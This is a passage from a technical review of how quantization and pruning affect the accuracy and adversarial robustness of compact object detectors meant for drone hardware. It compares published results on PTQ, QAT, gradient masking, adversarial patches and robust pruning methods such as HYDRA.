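Post-training quantization (PTQ) involves no further training after rounding. Quantization-aware training (QAT) continues to train the network while simulating the rounding, so the parameters reach values that still work once rounded. Rounding has no useful gradient, so QAT uses the straight-through estimator, which rounds normally when computing the output but computes the gradient as if rounding had left the numbers unchanged. The finished engine does the same arithmetic with either method.

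### What detectors lose on clean and degraded images

*Optimization of Real-Time Object Detection on Edge Devices via Lightweight CNN Architectures* (Jabbar, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared PTQ and QAT for five compact detectors on a Jetson Nano, an older module than the Orin Nano. The table shows mAP50 on clean COCO images.

| Detector | Parameters | FP32 | INT8 with PTQ | INT8 with QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
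| YOLOv5 small | 7.2 million | 46.2% | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| SSD-MobileNetV2 | 4.3 million | 40.1% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 3.9 million | 42.8% | 40.1% | 42.0% |
| SSD-Lite-MobileNetV3 | 3.4 million | 41.5% | 39.7% | 41.1% |
| NanoDet-m | 2.5 million | 38.5% | 37.4% | 38.2% |

QAT recovered most of the loss in every case after 10,000 training batches of 16 images. The reported speedup for YOLOv5 small, from 142 to 45 milliseconds per image, is hard to explain because the Jetson Nano's old graphics chip appears to lack hardware for INT8 arithmetic. Even 45 milliseconds is over the frame budget.

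Jabbar and colleagues attribute the larger losses of YOLOv5 and EfficientDet partly to their activation function, SiLU, whose outputs cover a wide and lopsided range. They credit NanoDet's small loss partly to its head, which predicts a probability distribution for each side of a box instead of a single number. Chen and colleagues blame a very similar component of YOLOv8 and YOLO11 for a collapse in accuracy when the software for some Chinese AI chips converts it to INT8. Both could be right, because Chen and colleagues object to operations that this software supports badly, not to the rounding itself. YOLO26 no longer has the component, and *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) reports that the INT8 version of YOLO26 keeps nearly the same mAP as the original.

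However, a newer design does not guarantee a small loss. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) applied static PTQ to all five sizes of YOLO12, using a desktop graphics card (an RTX 2070) and TensorRT, Nvidia's software for building inference engines. The table uses the stricter version of mAP, and the last two columns show how much of its clean score each engine lost under light random noise.

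| YOLO12 size | mAP, FP32 | mAP, INT8 | Time, FP32 | Time, FP16 | Time, INT8 | Lost to noise, FP32 | Lost to noise, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5% | 33.3% | 3.8 ms | 2.2 ms | 2.6 ms | 24.5% | 29.4% |
| Small | 47.6% | 41.1% | 8.6 ms | 3.5 ms | 4.0 ms | 18.5% | 23.6% |
| Medium | 52.3% | 48.5% | 20.5 ms | 6.3 ms | 6.9 ms | 13.3% | 17.2% |
| Large | 53.5% | 50.8% | 30.3 ms | 10.2 ms | 11.5 ms | 12.0% | 18.4% |
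| Extra-large | 55.1% | 52.0% | 61.3 ms | 18.2 ms | 18.4 ms | 11.1% | 12.5% |

INT8 was 1.5 to 3.3 times faster than FP32 but lowered mAP by about 3 to 7 points, with the largest losses in the two smallest models. FP16 was faster than INT8 at every model size and lost almost no accuracy. INT8 may well be faster than FP16 on a Jetson module, but a team should time both before accepting the accuracy loss.

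Quantization lowered YOLO12 nano's mAP50 by 9 points, or 16% of its score. YOLOv8 small lost a similar share, 17%, on VOC after adversarial training. If the two losses multiply, a compact detector that is both adversarially trained and quantized could lose about 30% of its clean score. This is only a rough guess, since the figures come from different models and datasets.

INT8 quantization made every model more sensitive to noise, but its effect on sensitivity to blur varied by model. Under moderate blur, the small and medium models lost a slightly smaller share of their scores in INT8 than in FP32, while the extra-large model lost a larger share.

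Karimov and colleagues tried to reduce this sensitivity by degrading half of the 1,000 calibration images with noise, blur, low contrast or heavy compression. This made little difference to the nano and small models. They report a benefit for the extra-large model, but there was a real gain only under stronger noise, where its score rose from 34.0% to 36.2%. With the new calibration, it lost a smaller share of its score to blur (12.2% instead of 15.1%) and light noise (9.6% instead of 12.5%), but its clean score was also 1.7 points lower. Applying these losses to the clean scores gives the same final score with either calibration, 44.2% under blur and 45.5% under light noise.

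The weak result makes sense because calibration sets only the scales and zero points. The parameters keep their trained values, so the network does not learn to recognise a car in a noisy image. Calibrating on attacked images would probably help little for the same reason.

Detectors seem to lose more accuracy from rounding on aerial images. In *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026), PTQ reduced a small transformer-based detector's accuracy considerably more on VisDrone, a dataset filmed from drones, than on COCO, and accuracy fell most on small objects. QAT recovered 1.9 to 3.1 points of mAP on COCO. Compact YOLO models may behave differently, but the COCO losses in the two tables above could well understate the loss on a drone.

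At 4 bits the rounding is much coarser, with only 16 possible values. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) rounded only the parameters of several image classifiers to 4 bits, and found that this can leave accuracy on clean images nearly intact while making a network worse at handling poor ones. DeiT-small, a vision transformer, lost 0.9 points of accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, but 5.6 points under the most severe loss of contrast and 4.3 under the most severe noise.

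Their remedy leaves the quantized network alone and adds a small correction to its last layer:

z = ( W + (α/r) · B · A ) · u

Here u is the features that reach the last layer, W is that layer's rounded parameters, and z is the class scores. A and B are two thin matrices trained on 5% of the clean ImageNet training images, and α/r is a fixed scaling factor. The correction adds about 0.3 megabytes to DeiT-small, so an operator could send it to robots in the field over a slow link. It recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost to low contrast but only 0.4 of the 4.3 lost to noise, perhaps because a correction in the last layer can't restore detail that earlier layers lost.

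The largest reported gain, 7.4 points for a ResNet-50 under one kind of noise, has little to do with quantization. The network shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, so most of it evidently stayed at full precision, and it had lost just 0.15 points to begin with. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues did not test detectors or deliberate attacks.

### How small disturbances survive rounding

Rounding can erase the small disturbances an attack causes, but it can also enlarge them. With a step of 0.047, a disturbance of 0.01 moves the activation of 1.00 from 21.25 steps to 21.46, and the software still stores 21, which removes the disturbance. A disturbance of 0.02, also less than half a step, moves the activation to 21.68, and the software stores 22. Rounding has enlarged this disturbance from 0.02 to 0.047.

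If activations are spread evenly between quantization steps, a disturbance of a fifth of a step disappears four times out of five and grows to a full step otherwise, so its average size does not change. Rounding helps more when many activations are exactly 0, because a small disturbance there rounds back to 0. This is common after functions that set negative values to 0.

Disturbances also grow as they pass through the network. If each layer enlarges a disturbance by a factor of 1.3, twenty layers enlarge it about 190 times. A disturbance that starts at 0.005, about a tenth of a quantization step, would reach 0.95, or about twenty steps, which is too large for rounding to remove. Early layers will round away part of it, but each layer has thousands of activations, and some will lie close enough to a rounding boundary for the disturbance to get through.

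INT8 quantization also doesn't remove adversarial perturbations at the input. Camera images already use 8-bit values, so even a change of one brightness level survives, and a budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight levels. Rounding can erase such perturbations only if it leaves the image with far fewer levels, which also removes real detail.

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) seem to have been the first to use this amplification to explain why quantized networks are vulnerable, though they credit the effect itself to earlier work by Liao and colleagues. They rounded the activations of a large CIFAR-10 classifier to between 1 and 5 bits and attacked it with a single gradient step of 8/255. With 3-bit activations, rounding reduced the disturbance measured after the first layer for attack budgets up to about 3/255 and enlarged it for larger budgets.

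Their remedy is to stop the growth, so that disturbances stay small enough for rounding to remove. As in LipSSD, this means keeping each layer's Lipschitz constant close to 1, but Lin and colleagues do it by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = class loss + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

W is a layer's matrix of parameters, I is the identity matrix, and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when WᵀW equals I, in which case the layer neither enlarges nor shrinks its input. The table shows the classifier's accuracy.

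| Activations | Clean, ordinary | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 51.3% |

At 5 bits, the ordinary network lost almost no accuracy on clean images but 9 points under attack, so a test on clean images alone would have missed the damage. With the penalty, the quantized versions did slightly better than the full-precision one, but most of the improvement came from the penalty itself, which added 9.8 points at full precision. Quantization added at most 2.7 more.

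A single-step attack is weak, and defensive quantization gave little protection under PGD with the same budget, with 4% accuracy compared with 1% for the ordinary network. It helped more when combined with PGD adversarial training, raising accuracy under attack from 44% to 50% and clean accuracy from 86.6% to 87.5%. Lin and colleagues did not test INT8, whose steps are eight times finer than those of a 5-bit network, so their results don't show that INT8 has the same weakness.

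Rounding the parameters adds a separate error. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, a 2021 paper, measures the maximum amount by which the rounding error in a layer's parameters can stretch any input. Engineers could use this measure without test images to find layers that should stay at higher precision.

### Why a quantized network can look robust

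PGD needs a useful gradient, but rounding turns a smooth function into a series of flat steps. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking TinyML* that the gradient of a rounded function is zero on every flat part and undefined at every jump. An attack that computes the gradient through the real rounding operation gets zero for every pixel and leaves the picture unchanged, so the network scores as well under attack as it does on clean pictures. This is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which the attack fails because the gradient is useless, not because the network makes fewer errors.

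Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*. The Carlini-Wagner attack cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier from 88.6% to 0%, but that of its 8-bit version only from 88.3% to 87.9%. The software for the 8-bit version could not compute gradients. Under salt-and-pepper noise, which needs no gradient, the 8-bit versions of two networks did better than the originals, and those of three others did worse. Shen and colleagues attribute the high scores against gradient-based attacks to gradient masking, so their recommendation of PTQ rests mainly on tests with pictures from other cameras and settings.

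Masking is harder to recognise when the gradient is misleading but not zero. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) reports that 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, cut a normally trained classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 3.2%. Under the same attack, the PTQ version fell to 8.3%, but the QAT version kept 52.6%. The paper concludes that QAT retains more accuracy under attack. However, the QAT network had never trained on attacked images, and simulated rounding alone is unlikely to have made it that robust. The attack also seems to have been weak in general, since an adversarially trained version scored 74.5% under it, more than the 71.6% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached against AutoAttack with a network of 79 million parameters.

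*Defensive Quantization* uses a simple check for masking: an attacker with access to the network should do at least as much damage as one who must compute the attack on another network. Lin and colleagues rebuilt an earlier defence that combined adversarial training with 2-bit rounding and a tanh activation function. It scored 71.0% under a direct attack but 61.6% under an attack transferred from another network, so something other than robustness was weakening the direct attack. With a different activation function, the direct attack was stronger, as expected, and the network was slightly less robust than the full-precision one.

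To avoid this problem, an evaluation can compute surrogate gradients with the straight-through trick that QAT uses, which gives the attack a direction to follow. It can also compute the attack on the full-precision model and transfer it to the quantized one, which should work well because the two models compute nearly the same function. Both methods may miss changes the compiler made to the network, so a third test should send altered images to the compiled engine and use only its outputs. The lowest accuracy across the three tests is the best estimate of robust accuracy.

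Query-based tests are slow. If one image takes 5,000 queries at 20 milliseconds each, a thousand images take about 28 hours, which is feasible in a laboratory. These tests can also underestimate how vulnerable a network is. In Huckelberry and colleagues' experiments, the best query-based attack using confidence scores lowered an INT8 CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 19.7 points. They also trained a stand-in network on the classifier's answers to 50,000 images and attacked the stand-in. The resulting adversarial images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, cut the original classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, even though the two networks agreed on only about five images in six.

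*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) contains the most careful comparison of FP32 and INT8, but its networks decode brain signals, not images. For each of nine people, Rehman and Shafique trained small networks to recognise which movement the person was imagining. The table gives the accuracy of one of these networks, EEGNet, under PGD with 20 steps and five random starts. For the quantized versions, the attack used surrogate gradients.

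| Version | Clean | Direct attack | Attack transferred from FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 57.4% | 22.8% | – |
| INT8 with PTQ | 57.4% | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| INT8 with QAT | 57.5% | 22.5% | 22.7% |

INT8 quantization neither improved nor reduced robustness. Attacks computed on either the quantized or the unquantized model worked almost as well on the other. The two models' gradients also pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 for quantization-aware training (QAT), where 1 would mean identical directions.

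Rehman and Shafique then compiled the PTQ version with TensorRT on a Jetson Orin Nano. The compiled engine's predictions matched the simulation's for 97.4% of clean signals and 97.8% of attacked ones, so simulated quantization closely approximated the real device. They did not compute new attacks against the engine. INT8 made EEGNet 2.1 times slower, apparently because one layer had to stay in FP32 and the engine kept converting between formats. A second network, whose main layers ran in INT8, became 26% faster.

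*Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* (Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2023) argues the opposite, that QAT itself makes a network robust. A known defence penalises large values in the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its outputs respond to small changes in the input. The paper shows that QAT computes each layer's Jacobian when it works out the gradients, and concludes that QAT includes this defence. The argument fails because all ordinary training computes these Jacobians, with or without quantization, and computing them does not make them smaller.

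In their experiments, a network of about one million parameters, each rounded to one of as few as three values, averaged 8.3% higher accuracy than a standard benchmark network under attacks on CIFAR-10. Some of these attacks used no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain the whole gain. But the two networks also have different architectures, and the comparison does not separate the effect of architecture from that of quantization.

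### Patches at low precision

Patches depend less on fine numerical detail than pixel perturbations do. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) optimised patches on 32-bit image classifiers and tested them on quantized versions. The table shows the success rate of one kind of patch, LAVAN. All the quantized versions were made with QAT except the last, which was made with PTQ.

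| Classifier | Dataset | 32-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 79.9% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 85.6% | 82.3% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 98.1% | – | 64.9% | 60.0% | 52.3% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | 89.1% | 60.1% | – | 55.3% | 50.7% |
| Swin-S | ImageNet | 91.8% | 62.1% | – | – | – |

Patches still worked at every precision, but on ImageNet, quantization weakened them much more than the team's conclusions suggest. Going from 32 to 8 bits lowered the patches' success rate against Inception v3 by 29 percentage points, and going from 8 to 2 bits lowered it by only 9 more.

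Rounding to 8 bits shouldn't change a network that much. Further training had probably turned the QAT versions into somewhat different networks, so the patches were transferring between models. The gradients fit this explanation. For patches, the gradients of the 32-bit and 8-bit versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.998 in Rehman and Shafique's experiment.

The drop for Swin-S is harder to explain, because PTQ involves no further training. A patch might drive activations beyond the calibrated range, where the engine clips them. But percentile calibration, which clips more, gave a slightly higher success rate of 63.7%, so clipping probably isn't the whole explanation.

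Patches also kept working when the team moved or turned them. Against the 2-bit ResNet-56, rotating the patch 30 degrees lowered the success rate from 73.1% to 70.4%, and shifting it 18 pixels in each direction lowered the rate to 70.1%. All these figures probably understate the threat from an attacker who recovers a crashed drone, since that attacker could optimise the patch directly for the quantized network.

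The 2025 paper by the same team shows that a change in precision can also weaken adversarial training against patches. This training roughly halved the success rate of an 8-by-8-pixel patch against a QAT classifier, from 81.6% to 40.6%. When the team used a patch made at 4 bits, a precision the training had not covered, the success rate rose to 71.4%. With PTQ, it rose from 45.4% to 75.2%. The team changed the bit width of the patch, not the classifier, so the result concerns unfamiliar patches more than unfamiliar hardware.

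Guesmi and colleagues propose QADT-R, a defence that picks a random bit width (32, 8, 5, 4 or 2) for each training step, creates patches under simulated rounding, and adds random noise to the gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, familiar patches succeeded 24.2% of the time, compared with 46.7% under ordinary patch training, and unfamiliar patches succeeded 26.7% of the time, compared with 73.7%. Clean accuracy was 84.3%, 3.5 points below ordinary QAT.

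The QADT-R results call for caution. Disturbing the gradients is meant to make patches harder to optimise, but it is also how gradient masking arises, and the paper's main experiments include no adaptive attack designed to get around it. The paper's tables also conflict, because QADT-R works better as precision falls in the main CIFAR-10 results, but the complete method works worse in the experiment that removes its parts one by one. Like the transfer experiments, these results are for classifiers.

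### From classifiers to a detector in flight

No published study through 2026 seems to have measured how well an INT8 detector resists attack on a drone's own hardware. *PatchBlock* (2026) comes close. It tests adversarial patches against a YOLOv4 person detector on Jetson Orin and Orin Nano boards, but it compares results with and without an image-cleaning filter rather than at different precisions.

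The results for classifiers and brain-signal decoders suggest that an INT8 detector would be about as vulnerable as its FP32 original. But a detector's fixed score threshold is a weakness that classifiers lack. With ARMOR, the average confidence for cars carrying defence-aware patches in the side street was fairly close to that threshold, so a small change in the scores could hide many of them, even if rounding didn't affect the attack itself. Engineers should therefore choose the threshold again after quantization, using scores from the compiled engine.

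Adversarially trained networks may also lose more accuracy than ordinary ones when quantized. In Guesmi and colleagues' 2025 experiments, PTQ lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points in a normally trained classifier and by 13.0 points in an adversarially trained one. Combining adversarial training with QAT reduced the second loss to 6.4 points. Clean accuracy does not depend on the quality of the attack used in testing, so this comparison is more reliable than the team's robustness scores.

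For a hardened detector, FP16 is the safer choice if the chip runs it fast enough. In the YOLO12 tests, FP16 changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.04 points, and it lost almost the same amount of accuracy as FP32 under noise and blur. If only INT8 is fast enough, quantization-aware training with adversarial images in every batch is probably better than hardening the detector first and quantizing it afterwards.

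INT8 could also help indirectly, by making room for a larger network. In the integer-only transformer study, a large INT8 model was more accurate than a small floating-point one that used the same memory and computation. The parameters of YOLOv8 small take up about 11 megabytes in INT8, compared with 13 megabytes for YOLOv8 nano in FP32. If low capacity limits the robustness of nano models, an adversarially trained small model in INT8 might resist attacks better than a nano model at full precision. The larger model would be practical only if the drone's chip runs INT8 faster than FP32.

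## Pruning, and combining it with quantization and adversarial training

Pruning shrinks a trained network by deleting parameters that contribute little to its output. It is useful for drones because a team could adversarially train a large detector, which has enough capacity to learn a robust solution, and then prune it until it can process each frame in time. How much robustness remains depends on which parameters are deleted, and the common pruning rules choose them without testing the network on adversarial examples.

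### Deleting weights or whole channels

Unstructured pruning sets single weights to zero. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write the task as a search for a mask:

min(m) Σ L( f(x; θ ⊙ m), y ), with at most k ones in m

The mask m is a list of zeros and ones as long as the list of parameters θ, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero in the mask deletes a weight. A network with 3 million parameters has 2^3,000,000 possible masks, far too many to try, so pruning programs use a rule of thumb, usually deleting the weights with the smallest magnitudes.

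Structured pruning deletes whole filters. A filter is the group of weights that produces one channel of a layer's output, so deleting it also makes the next layer's weights for that channel unnecessary. The usual method is to delete the filters whose weights have the smallest sums of absolute values.

A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights. If unstructured pruning sets 90% of them to zero, a Jetson normally still does every multiplication, because its fast routines work on full blocks of numbers. Structured pruning that halves the channels throughout the network leaves the layer with 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 weights and a quarter of the arithmetic. The result is an ordinary, smaller network that runs on any chip. The Orin modules can skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but ordinary unstructured pruning does not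 produce this pattern.

Pruning often cuts processing time by a much smaller percentage than it cuts filters. When Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) deleted half the filters of four image classifiers in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, processing time on a server processor fell by only 9% to 15%.

### Why small weights can matter

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights because they usually have little effect on clean images, but they can matter more under attack. For example, a unit might compute a − 0.1b, where b is close to 0 on clean images. Deleting the weight on b barely changes the clean output. But if an attack raises a by 0.3 and b by 3, the two changes cancel out with the weight in place, while without it the output rises by 0.3. Fine-tuning on clean images will not restore the weight, because its absence causes no errors on them.

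Pruning lowers the limit on how much an attack can change a linear unit's output, which is one reason to expect it to improve robustness. If the attack can change each input by at most ε, it can change the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and each deleted weight lowers that sum. In a deep network, however, the remaining weights can grow during fine-tuning, and the network has less capacity to learn a decision boundary that stays far from every image.

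Experiments on adversarially trained networks mostly favour the capacity argument. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trained a small classifier with 460,000 parameters from scratch, leaving out 75% of its weights. The reduced network kept 92% of the full network's clean accuracy with normal training, but with adversarial training it kept only 74% of the full network's robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and 79% at 2/255.

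### Choosing weights under attack

HYDRA selects which weights to prune using scores learned on adversarial images instead of weight size. It starts from an adversarially trained network, freezes the weights, and gives each one a score initially proportional to its value. For each batch, it generates adversarial images with PGD, runs the network using only the k weights with the highest absolute scores, and updates all the scores to lower the loss. Pruned weights can return if they prove useful against attacks, because their scores are updated too. After 20 epochs, HYDRA fixes the pruning mask and continues adversarial training on the remaining weights.

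HYDRA's results depend heavily on its starting scores, which make the search begin with the mask that pruning by size would choose. With random starting scores, HYDRA did worse than pruning by size when it deleted 90% or 95% of the weights.

The table gives the accuracy of VGG16, a classifier with 15.3 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255. "From scratch" means adversarial training of a network that is sparse from the start.

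| Weights deleted | Clean, by size | Clean, HYDRA | Attacked, from scratch | Attacked, by size | Attacked, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 82.7% | – | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| 90% | 78.8% | 80.5% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 76.7% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 63.2% | 73.2% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

HYDRA's robustness is unlikely to come from gradient masking. Both the full network and the one with 95% of its weights deleted scored lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, by nearly the same amount. Their AutoAttack scores were 48.3% and 44.8%, respectively.

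In another experiment, Sehwag and colleagues took a normally trained VGG16 with 0% robust accuracy and searched for the half of its weights that worked best under attack. The pruned network reached 43.5% robust accuracy without any change to the remaining weights. Choosing which weights to keep can therefore be enough to make a network considerably more robust.

These results are less encouraging for compact detectors, which have few weights to spare. With 99% of the weights deleted, HYDRA's robust accuracy was 41.6% for ResNet-18 but only 26.4% for the much smaller MobileNetV2. An earlier method scored 10% on MobileNetV2 both with and without an attack, no better than guessing among ten classes.

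HYDRA also performs poorly when it removes whole filters, the only kind of pruning here that would speed up a Jetson. With half the filters removed, VGG16's clean accuracy fell to 52.9% and its robust accuracy to 38.0%. Pruning by magnitude gave 51.8% and 34.7%, so HYDRA's learned scores helped. Still, neither network is accurate enough to use.

Piras and colleagues later tested HYDRA and nine other methods for unstructured pruning with AutoAttack at 8/255. Their results suggest that choosing weights by size is not the main problem. With 90% of weights deleted from every layer, ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 39.7% when pruned by size and 43.3% when pruned with HYDRA. A formula that takes little compute and sets a different share for each layer raised the accuracy of pruning by size to 42.2%. Across two networks and three pruning rates, the formula closed between half and four fifths of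 the gap to HYDRA. A team without time to learn a mask should at least let the share vary between layers.

### Why studies disagree about pruning

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews experiments in which pruning without adversarial training made networks less robust in some cases and more robust in others. Nearly all of the evidence comes from attacks on classifiers, though one reviewed study tested natural corruption instead.

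The experiments with positive results used weaker attacks. Jordao and Pedrini, in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), removed filters and layers, briefly fine-tuned the networks on clean images, and reported up to 4.29 points more accuracy under attack. The gains were larger when they computed the attack on a different architecture, as one would expect if pruning mainly makes the network differ from the one the attacker used. Neither they nor the other team with positive results tested PGD. In a 2018 experiment with PGD, neither the pruned nor the original network withstood the attack without adversarial training. Piras and colleagues also warn that tests with a single gradient step are unreliable. Even for methods designed for robustness, the scores they measured with AutoAttack were 1.7 to 6.4 points below the PGD scores in the original papers.

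The pruning rate explains some of the remaining disagreement. Pavlitska and colleagues found fairly consistently that lightly pruning an adversarially trained network does little harm and can even help. Beyond a critical rate, robust accuracy falls before clean accuracy, so engineers who prune until clean accuracy starts to drop have probably already lost robustness.

The effect of pruning on robustness also depends on whether the network was robust beforehand. Vora and colleagues removed 10% to 50% of the filters from classifiers that had no adversarial training, and concluded that pruning does not affect robustness. They tested attacks rather than natural corruption, but they computed the attacks on the unpruned networks and then used them on the pruned ones. Their PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. Under this attack,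 the unpruned networks scored 7% to 8% on CIFAR-10, less than random guessing, so pruning could hardly have made them worse.

In the few cases where accuracy under attack rose noticeably, extra training is a likely explanation. MobileNet's accuracy under one weaker attack rose from 58.8% to 64.9% after 10% of its filters were deleted. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 79.2% to 83.7%, because the original network had been trained for only 10 passes through the data and pruning came with further training.

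Evidence on detectors is scarce. In *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Cygert and Czyżewski (2021) pruned Faster R-CNN on street scenes by gradually setting filters to zero during training. They tested it with natural corruption, not adversarial attacks. The table shows mAP on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German streets.

| Pruning | Clean | Blur | Simulated weather |
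|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 4.9% | 15.2% |
| 50% of weights | 35.1% | 4.7% | 15.1% |
| 95% of weights | 32.3% | 2.9% | 11.5% |
| 30% of filters | 35.2% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 50% of filters | 33.7% | 2.7% | 10.5% |
| 70% of filters | 33.0% | 2.3% | 8.8% |

Deleting 30% of the filters left the clean score unchanged but lowered the score under blur by a quarter. Pavlitska and colleagues found the same order of losses under attack. On another dataset, deleting 70% of the filters from detectors trained on daytime pictures lowered their daytime score by 8% and their night-time score by 13%. The losses also differed between object classes, so a good average can hide a large loss on a rare type of vehicle.

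Cygert and Czyżewski more than offset the damage from pruning by adding colour changes, blur and noise to the training data. With this training, the detector pruned to half its filters scored 24.3% in simulated weather, compared with 15.2% for the unpruned detector without it.

*NumbOD* (2024) tests an attack on pruned detectors. The attack worked at every pruning rate from 0 to 80%, even when the detectors had lost nearly all their accuracy on ordinary images. Like Vora and colleagues' classifiers, these detectors had little robustness for pruning to remove, so the test shows only that pruning alone is not a defence.

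### The order of pruning and adversarial training

A team can prune a network before, during or after adversarial training. Pruning first takes the least compute if the pruning is structured, because every attack and update then runs on the smaller network. But the network loses capacity before it has learned to resist attacks. In the "from scratch" column for VGG16, robust accuracy is about 4 points lower than with HYDRA when 90% of the weights are removed, and 17 points lower at 99%.

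Pruning after adversarial training starts from a full network that is already robust. Removing weights makes it less robust, so it needs more adversarial training afterwards. HYDRA trains the full network for 100 epochs, chooses the pruning mask over 20, and trains the pruned network for another 100. With ten PGD steps per update, this takes about 24 times as much computation as 100 epochs of normal training, and choosing the mask accounts for only a small part of it.

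Pruning during adversarial training needs only one run, though each update takes more computation. The program can delete weights and restore others as the network learns, so the network doesn't have to recover from losing many weights at once. But a team that later needs a network of a different size has to repeat the whole run.

The next table shows Piras and colleagues' AutoAttack scores for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. RobustBird finds a small network through brief adversarial training, then trains it from scratch. HARP learns both which weights to keep and how many to keep in each layer. PwoA repairs the pruned network by distillation from the unpruned one, without generating new attacks. FlyingBird restores deleted weights that have large gradients. TwinRep writes each weight as a product of two learned numbers, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero during training.

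| Method | When it prunes | 90% of weights deleted | 99% of weights deleted | 50% of filters deleted | 90% of filters deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBird | Before main training | 43.4% | 37.1% | – | – |
| HYDRA | After | 43.3% | 38.8% | – | – |
| PwoA | After | 45.4% | 29.0% | 44.8% | 28.6% |
| HARP | After | 45.4% | 45.5% | 42.7% | 41.6% |
| FlyingBird | During | 46.5% | 42.0% | – | – |
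| TwinRep | During | 42.9% | 36.1% | 45.6% | 44.3% |

The order of pruning and training matters less than one might expect. With 90% of the weights deleted, all six methods are within 4 points of each other, and RobustBird does as well as HYDRA although it prunes before the main training. RobustBird uses attacks to find the small network, which avoids the usual weakness of pruning first.

Retraining a pruned network without adversarial examples is riskier. HARP and PwoA start from the same robust ResNet-18, which scored 49.5% before pruning, but PwoA retrains it by distillation on clean images. With half the filters removed, PwoA scores slightly higher than HARP and needs less computation. With 90% removed, it scores 13 points lower. Distillation on clean images seems to preserve robustness only while the pruned network still resembles the original.

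TwinRep's filter-pruning results are the most useful for a drone. Its robust accuracy fell by only 1.3 points as the share of filters removed rose from 50% to 90%, and its clean accuracy stayed close to 80%. HYDRA's collapse is therefore not typical of structured pruning. But ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters for a task with ten classes and tiny images, so it probably has far more spare channels than a YOLO model of the same size.

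The best pruning method also depends on the strength of the attack. When Piras and colleagues compared HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird was usually the most robust near 8/255, and HYDRA was the most robust against larger perturbations. A ranking at 8/255 alone could therefore mislead a team that trains a compact detector with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

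### Adding quantization

Quantization normally comes last, since the inference engine needs the final weights. Sehwag and colleagues pruned 99% of the weights from a VGG16, then quantized the rest to 8 bits. Quantization lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.5 points, about as much as it did in the unpruned network, so pruning had not made quantization more harmful.

They could not run PGD on the rounded network, so they used attacks transferred from the original network and an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Under the output-only attack, the pruned network scored 52.4% at 12 bits, 61.2% at 8 bits and 65.4% at 6 bits. Coarser rounding probably hid the small changes in output that the attack relies on. The same network scored 41.7% under PGD at full precision, so none of these higher scores is a good estimate of its robustness.

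*The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, examined whether the robustness losses from several kinds of compression add up. It combined quantization, pruning and clustering, which makes groups of weights share one value, on models meant for microcontrollers. The researchers used single-step attacks and PGD in both training and testing. Compression generally reduced robustness, but combining methods did no more harm than using one alone, and some methods helped against small perturbations.

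This result is encouraging for anyone who has to both prune and quantize, although it comes from microcontroller models, which are far smaller than a drone's detector. One possible reason for it is that pruning and quantization remove some of the same spare capacity. If so, the losses might start to add up once little of it remains.

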